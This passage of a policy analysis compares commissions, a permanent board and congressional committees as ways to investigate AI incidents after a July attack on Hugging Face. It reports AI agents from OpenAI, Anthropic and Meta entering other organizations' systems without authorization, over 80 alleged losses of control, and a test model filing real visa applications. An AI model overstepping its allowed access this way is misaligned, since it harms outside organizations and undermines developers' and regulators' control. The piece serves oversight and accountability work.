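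Congress could shorten this timetable and still keep the inquiry broad. The 9/11 law allowed interim reports, and METR published its findings 44 days after the attack ended. An AI law could require a factual account within three months of the commission's first meeting and the main rerun tests within six, and keep the longer deadline for judgments about management and government policy. With a preservation duty already in force, investigators could then test the model while OpenAI still had the equipment and staff to run it.

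## Commission, permanent board or congressional committee: the proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several lawyers, legislators and former officials wanted the federal government to stop relying on AI companies' own accounts of what their systems had done. Some proposed a temporary commission, some a permanent board like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and some an investigation by Congress. None of their bills had become law by early December, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

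### A commission to design policy

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) called on Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would make its first report in six months. Baird, who advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo during the Biden administration, wants the commission to answer four questions. What should the federal government do about AI, and which abilities does it need to build? What should developers and the businesses that use their systems be responsible for, and how should the government enforce those responsibilities? How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks? Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

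Baird's commission would design policy. It could answer these questions without reading a transcript or questioning an engineer. Baird does not ask for subpoena power or propose that the commission investigate the July attack or any other event.

The membership she suggests suits that purpose. It would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and business, including AI developers. Committee leaders who had helped write a recommendation might be more willing to pass it, and such allies might have helped the 9/11 Commission when it asked Congress to reorganize its own committees. But an investigation would need different members, because an AI company's executive could not credibly judge that company's conduct.

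One of the two precedents Baird cites is the Aspin–Brown Commission, on which she served. Congress created it in 1994 to reconsider the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. She credits it with proposing that the agencies turn toward threats such as international terrorism years before most Americans understood the danger. That was good advice, but eight years after Aspin–Brown reported, the 9/11 Commission found the agencies still badly organized against al-Qaeda.

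Baird's other precedent is the response to 9/11, where she stresses the role of a private group. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, convened a task force on national security. Within six months it had drawn up a detailed plan for agencies to share intelligence more freely. Baird says agencies began to follow the plan while the 9/11 Commission was incorporating it into its own findings. The ideas passed easily to the commission because Philip Zelikow had directed the task force before he directed the commission's staff. Policy experts can evidently start this kind of work without waiting for a law, but investigators usually need one because a foundation cannot compel a company to hand over its records.

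Baird hoped to have recommendations ready for the new Congress by the spring of 2027, which was optimistic even in October. The last federal commission on AI missed a similar deadline. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defense act that became law in August 2018, and asked for a first report within 180 days. The commission did not meet in full until the following March, and its report came out at the end of July, almost a year after the law.

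That commission's final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long. It urged the government to spend far more on AI research, rebuild American chip manufacturing and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Congress put some of its proposals into later defense acts, and the government followed much of its advice on chips, although many others were pressing for the same policies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and other members held senior jobs at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Critics objected that people whose companies sold AI to the government were advising it to buy more.

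In June 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, were among the sponsors of the National AI Commission Act, which had much the same purpose as Baird's proposal. Each party would have filled ten of the commission's 20 seats, and the commission would have had six months to produce an interim report on how to regulate AI. The House never voted on the bill. In February 2024 House leaders set up a bipartisan task force of 24 members, with Lieu as co-chairman, and it published its report that December. The House could do this without the approval of the Senate or the president, and without giving outsiders a say.

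### A permanent board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, the lawyers who doubted that state reporting laws covered the July attack, want a federal body modeled on the NTSB. Their September 2026 article in The Guardian, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, proposes a body that could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff to examine the AI systems involved, and could work with outside experts such as METR. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records after a crash, they wrote, but the only people they knew of who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They overlook Hugging Face's investigation of its own servers, but they are right about the evidence on OpenAI's side.

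They also offer developers some protection. The body could open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and would then have to keep to that incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not have to answer several investigations at once.

The criteria would be the hard part to write. Arnold and Llerena had criticized the state laws for making developers classify an incident before anyone had investigated it. A board's criteria would need to depend on facts visible at the start, like the deaths or substantial aircraft damage that the NTSB looks for. "An AI agent entered another organization's computers without permission" would be a workable test, but "a model escaped its developer's control" probably would not, since the parties could argue for months about what control means.

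Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more developed version in September. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). As at the NTSB, the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal fault. It would also study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, who are well suited to reconstructing a break-in. To find out why a model attempted one, the board would also need researchers who can run experiments on models.

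As Johnson describes the bill, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The July attack might not qualify, because Hugging Face is a private platform for models and datasets, though the board could perhaps review it as a near miss or a supply chain problem. A far milder episode fits the main definition better. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

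A board also has to hear about an incident before it can investigate. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal that an Australian government agency used. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not tell his government until September 10, when it wrote to a general email inbox. Even a board with strong powers could not have helped during those months unless the law also required OpenAI to report promptly.

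Markey's bill had only Democratic support when he introduced it. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on a proposal from members of both parties, who were also seeking safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. That bill has a better chance in the Senate than Markey's because it had support from both parties from the start.

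A July draft from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, would have officials including the directors of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency choose members of an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board," alongside experts from outside government. Such a board could draw on the agencies' expertise immediately, but it would be badly placed to criticize them the way the Three Mile Island commissioners criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

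### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried something like this for cybersecurity. In May 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, President Biden issued an executive order that called for a review board modeled on the NTSB. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* records two early doubts about the idea. Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, questioned whether the model would work in cybersecurity, which the government did not regulate the way it regulates aviation. Another critic thought a cyber NTSB would be "almost impossible" because of the time an investigation takes.

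Langevin's doubt also applies to AI. The NTSB can learn a great deal from a crashed airliner because regulators require airliners to carry flight recorders and their owners to keep maintenance records. No federal rule requires AI developers to keep equivalent records.

The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in early 2022. Its roughly 15 members were federal officials and security experts from private companies, all of whom had other jobs. It could not issue subpoenas. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead and never investigated SolarWinds. At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler testified that the board "should be a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian attacks.

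Its best work, published three months later, examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read email at 22 organizations. The victims included Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

The board also corrected Microsoft's account of the theft. In September 2023 the company said the key had probably leaked through a file saved when one of its systems crashed. It later told the board that it had no evidence the file had ever contained the key. Microsoft corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was wrong in a similar way, and in both cases outsiders with access to the evidence helped to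 correct the error.

The Microsoft review took less than eight months. In June 2024 the company's president told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the board had cited. So a board without subpoena power can produce a severe and useful report on a powerful company, at least when the company cooperates. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate because it sells a great deal of software to the federal government. A developer with fewer government customers might not cooperate.

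On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including this board. The members had to stop investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon got into American telephone networks. Biden had created the board by executive order and Congress had never written it into law, so the new administration could dismiss the members without anyone else's agreement. Any later secretary could appoint or remove members just as easily.

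### Congress as the investigator

A congressional committee could investigate without a new law. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government has to evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. That is a wider task than explaining one incident. Agents from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems, and an inquiry confined to OpenAI could not establish why several companies had the same problem within a few months.

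Congressional committees are well suited to investigating a serious AI incident because their members can put what they learn straight into a bill. The House Oversight Committee began this work with a hearing on December 2, 2026, described in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Democrats promised investigations starting in January. Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies could not call their models too strong or unpredictable to control while leaving gaps in their own systems.

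Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, opposed new rules at the same hearing but made a similar point about responsibility. He said the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions," because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. If he is right, a committee could learn much of what matters from emails and sworn testimony, which it can already demand.

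A committee would have more trouble with the rest. Members usually question witnesses in turns of about five minutes, which suits confrontation better than a discussion of training methods. Few committees employ anyone who could design the experiments needed to explain a model's behavior. Senator Josh Hawley's 16 questions to OpenAI were a reasonable start, but a committee also needs someone who understands the answers well enough to notice omissions.

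House members who want to build up that knowledge have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It intends to respond quickly to incidents by bringing developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so it could help a committee ask better questions but could not compel anyone to answer them.

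### The three forms compared

| | Temporary commission | Permanent board | Congressional committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow; Congress has to pass a law and then members have to find staff | Fast once it exists, but it may take years to set up | Fast, if the majority wants an inquiry |
| Accumulated expertise | Hires for one inquiry, then disperses | Grows with every case | Limited; members and staff change after elections |
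| Compulsion | Depends on its law | Standing powers, if Congress grants them | Subpoenas, which can take years to enforce in court |
| Exposure to politics | Party leaders choose the members, often in equal numbers | The president appoints the members and Congress sets the budget | The majority controls the inquiry |
| Public standing | High if the members agree; low if they split by party | High on technical questions | Often depends on which party the public supports |

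The best argument for a board is the number of incidents. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 cases of lost control to the state's investigators. Congress is not going to create a commission for each case, and most were probably too small to deserve one. But investigators who had studied all of them would be much better at understanding the next. The NTSB investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, most of them involving small private planes, and its staff bring that experience to the rare airliner crash.

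The NTSB also uses a company's expertise without letting the company run the investigation. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to assign technical staff, who help gather facts under the board's direction. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the companies' staff have no role in deciding the probable cause. An AI board could use a developer's engineers in the same way.

A permanent board, however, may not be quick or independent. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, in 1990, but it did not begin work until 1998. Trump's first budgets proposed abolishing it, and it survived because Congress kept funding it. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice chairman of the NTSB, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. A statute protects a board better than an executive order protected the Cyber Safety Review Board, but a president can still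 weaken a statutory board.

A board might also become too comfortable with the companies it deals with every month. Its engineers could come from the developers and hope to return to them. A commission investigates only one incident, so its members have less reason to worry about how their findings will affect the next case. They can also judge the government, including the board if it missed something in an earlier investigation. If commissioners appointed by both parties say that a company, a regulator and Congress all failed, some people who would not believe an agency will believe them. For an incident that killed people or shut down a power grid, a commission would probably be worth the delay.

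The case for a congressional committee rests on democratic accountability as well as speed. Voters can remove its members, while Baird's experts are unelected, as Markey's board would be. A House committee could ask as early as January who approved restarting OpenAI's tests. But an early partisan inquiry could make a later balanced one harder to arrange. In 2021, opponents of the proposed January 6 commission could point to the committees already investigating, though the Joint Inquiry's troubles had earlier helped supporters of the 9/11 Commission.

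### A board to secure the evidence and a commission to judge

These forms of inquiry can also work together, as they did to some extent after 9/11. In February 2002, nine months before Congress created the 9/11 Commission, NTSB specialists reconstructed the paths of the four hijacked planes from radar and flight recorder data. They did not have to wait for agreement on who would chair the inquiry, and the commission's staff later used their studies in its timeline.

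An AI board could do the same on a larger scale. In the first days after a serious incident it would order the developer to preserve its records, copy the transcripts and secure the model. Over the following months it would rerun the model and publish a factual account. For most incidents that would be enough. If the harm was very grave, or if the government's own conduct was in question, Congress could then create a commission, which would start from tested facts and spend its time on responsibility and policy.

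NASA tried another way to save time. After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, it wrote a charter for a board to investigate any future shuttle accident and assigned several seats in advance to the holders of particular government jobs. When Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA activated the board the same day, and it reported less than seven months later. But the charter made the board report to NASA, and members of Congress objected until NASA revised it. Congress could write a charter for an AI commission now, leaving only the members to be named after an incident. The two parties would find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know which incident the commission will examine.

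Dividing the work between a board and a commission would create a serious difficulty. Engineers may speak freely to a board that does not assign fault, but they may say less if they expect that a commission might use their words to decide who was responsible. The board could hand over its records and test results but keep its interviews confidential, and the commission would then question the same people again under oath. This would duplicate some work, which Arnold and Llerena want to avoid, but sharing the interviews would discourage candor in every board investigation, even though few would involve a commission.

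Until a board exists, other measures could secure some of the evidence. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify the government. This could give officials earlier warning, but reporting an incident does not preserve its records. The administration would also run the process, even though a later inquiry might need to examine the administration itself.

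A bill that Lieu introduced in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closer. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to take emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents to the department and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. They would also have to build in a way to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

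The two duties belong together. A government shutdown order could easily put a model out of investigators' reach, as OpenAI's own shutdown did in July, so the order should specify who may restart the model, where, and under what supervision.

### The incoming Congress

House Democrats are preparing for January, when they expect to run the chamber's committees and decide what to investigate. Creating a commission or a board is harder. Whichever party leads the Senate will need votes from the other to reach 60, and Trump could veto the bill.

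The parties are closer on AI than they were on the January 6 attack. Seven of the new caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley calls notable given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulating AI. Moran, a co-chairman, has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. In September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz and John Thune, two of the most influential Republicans in the Senate. In November, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote jointly to the director of national intelligence to urge a national effort against cyberattacks that use AI (Greig and Smalley, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, 2026).

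Incident reporting looks like the easiest point of agreement. It appears in the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released in November. The outline also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It will be harder to win support for those provisions from an administration that opposes regulation. But the White House has already demanded that companies disclose incidents, so opposing a law that requires disclosure would be awkward.

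The main disagreement is over whether Congress needs new rules. At the December hearing Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws were inadequate before he would consider more. He mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson points out that prosecutors using that law have to show that somebody intended to gain access without authorization, but in many of the reported cases no person asked an agent to break in. Burlison also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, because the technology may look entirely different by then. This is a fair objection to detailed rules but a weaker one to an inquiry, which could help to answer his question about existing law.

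The political risk of an inquiry is less evenly split between the parties than it was in 2002, but much more evenly than in 2021. Neither party has obvious reason to expect all the blame, since OpenAI made the decisions that led to the July attack and both parties would find it convenient to blame the companies. Republicans have more to fear, though, because the attack happened under a Republican president whose administration had resisted regulating the industry. Democrats could face questions about what the Biden administration left undone, but they no longer run the agencies whose recent conduct an inquiry would examine.

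A bill on reporting and preservation therefore seems more likely to pass in 2027 than one creating a board, and a full commission will probably have to wait for a more damaging incident. Republicans might accept a commission sooner if its mandate covered only the developer. But that commission could not ask what federal law enforcement did after Hugging Face reported the break-in, or why no federal agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate it.
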